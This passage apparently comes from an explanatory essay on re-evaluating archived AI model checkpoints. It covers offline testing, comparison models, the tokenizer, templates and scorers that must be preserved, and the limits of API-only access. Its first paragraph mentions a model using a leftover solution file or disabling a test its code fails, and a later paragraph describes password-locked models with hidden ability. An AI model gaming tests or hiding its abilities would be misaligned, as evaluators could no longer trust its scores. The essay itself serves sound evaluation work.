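Running the tasks offline stops a model from looking up answers. Tasks that download software need stored copies of it, ideally in the versions from the original test. All the new runs should have the same restriction. If the model had web access in the original test, the evaluators should repeat that test's procedure both with and without web access, or they might mistake the effect of losing web access for drift. A model working offline may still find a solution file left in the test environment, or disable a test that its code fails.

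Comparison models help catch other problems. Evaluators can rerun the original procedure on both the old checkpoint and an open model whose weights they hold. If both score several points higher than before, the environment or scorer has probably changed. Evaluators can also test later scaffolds on a much weaker model. If that model solves tasks that should be far beyond it, the scaffold may contain the answers.

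METR also suggests testing an evaluation procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the evaluators know. If the release-date methods can't bring out that ability, a small gain in condition 3 would be weak evidence that the old checkpoint had little hidden ability left.

### What has to survive besides the weights

Saved weights can't run by themselves. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, has to match the one from training. Chat models also need a template that marks where each message begins and who wrote it. With the wrong template, a model may still write fluent text but do worse, and an evaluator could mistake the lower score for a lack of ability.

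| Missing material | What the evaluators can no longer conclude |
|---|---|
| Weights | Anything that requires a new run |
| Tokenizer | Anything from a new run, because the model receives the wrong numbers |
| Chat template | That a low score reflects the model and not badly formatted input |
| Serving settings, such as numerical precision, context limit, temperature and reasoning level | That a changed score comes from elicitation and not from how the model was run |
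| Original prompts and scaffold | How much of the gain is drift and how much comes from unused methods |
| Task environments | How new scores compare with the reported one |
| Scorer | Whether the model improved or the grading became more lenient |
| Transcripts and results for each task | Why the model failed at first, and which tasks it gained or lost |
| Dated records of methods and budgets | Whether the developer could have used a method at release |

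A re-test can still be useful when one item is missing. Without the original prompts, for example, the evaluators can't run condition 2. They would know that the score rose 18 points, from the reported 24% to 42% with release-date methods, but not how much of that rise came from drift. The steps of 6 and 18 points would still be valid.

Evaluators can partly make up for missing materials. If the old scorer is gone but the model's old answers survive, they can grade the old and new answers with the same new scorer. If the task environments are gone, they can run conditions 2 to 5 on new tasks and compare those scores with one another. They can't compare those scores with the reported score, however, so they can't measure drift or show how many points the original test missed.

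Neglect is much harder to judge if the transcripts are lost, because an obvious fault wouldn't show up in the scores alone. Palisade's basic agent, for example, often ran out of turns before submitting a flag it had found.

Serving settings are easy to overlook because they can seem minor. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points when only its temperature changed, a drop more than half as large as the largest step in the invented example. The International Network's document advises evaluators to record the hosting company along with the model version, exact code version, prompts and scoring settings. It warns that without these details, people may not be able to interpret the logs later.

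Such materials disappear quickly. Fichte and colleagues wrote that looking for 20-year-old code and data "feels like digging through a burnt library". The source code of the solver siege seemed to be lost, although its compiled program still ran. Another solver, BerkMin, survived only as a program that needed an old software library, and they could not get it to run on a modern system. When they recompiled old solvers for modern 64-bit machines, the new versions often crashed or solved fewer formulas. The safest approach for a language model would therefore be to store the whole working system, including its software libraries, and run a few known tasks on it every year to check that the scores haven't changed.

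### What evaluators can't do through an API

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, identify three problems with research on models that outsiders can't run themselves. All three affect re-tests.

Outsiders can't verify that the model hasn't changed since the original test. A dated snapshot name makes it likely that the model is the same, but the company may change the hardware, software or numerical precision without telling anyone. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, promises lasting access to it and assures users that they can trust both. Evaluators could send the same test prompts every month and look for changes in the responses, but they might miss small ones.

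They also can't separate the model from the system around it. The company may add a hidden prompt, filter the answers or change how the model's output is sampled. If its filter blocks hacking questions in 2026 but didn't in 2024, repeating the original procedure could produce a lower score even with the same weights. Running an open reference model on the evaluators' own computers would reveal changes in their test environment, but not changes on the company's servers.

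The third problem is that an API limits what evaluators can do with a model. It may return only text, without the probabilities of possible answers, so evaluators can't use the simpler test formats that sometimes reveal more ability in weak models. They also can't add noise to the weights or measure the model's internal activity, and they can fine-tune it only if the company offers that service. Condition 5 then covers only the later methods that work through prompts, scaffolds and budgets, so its score could be well below what someone with the weights could reach.

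Evaluators also can't run the whole test offline. They can block the model's tools from accessing the web, but they still have to send every private task to the company's servers.

If the checkpoint solves a task through an API and the evaluators have ruled out leaked answers, that is still enough to show that the system the company is serving can do the task. Working out who should have discovered this earlier takes much more information, most of which only the developer has. The developer could run all five conditions on its stored weights, but it would be judging its own earlier work. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if they chose the release-date methods and the tasks before the developer ran anything.
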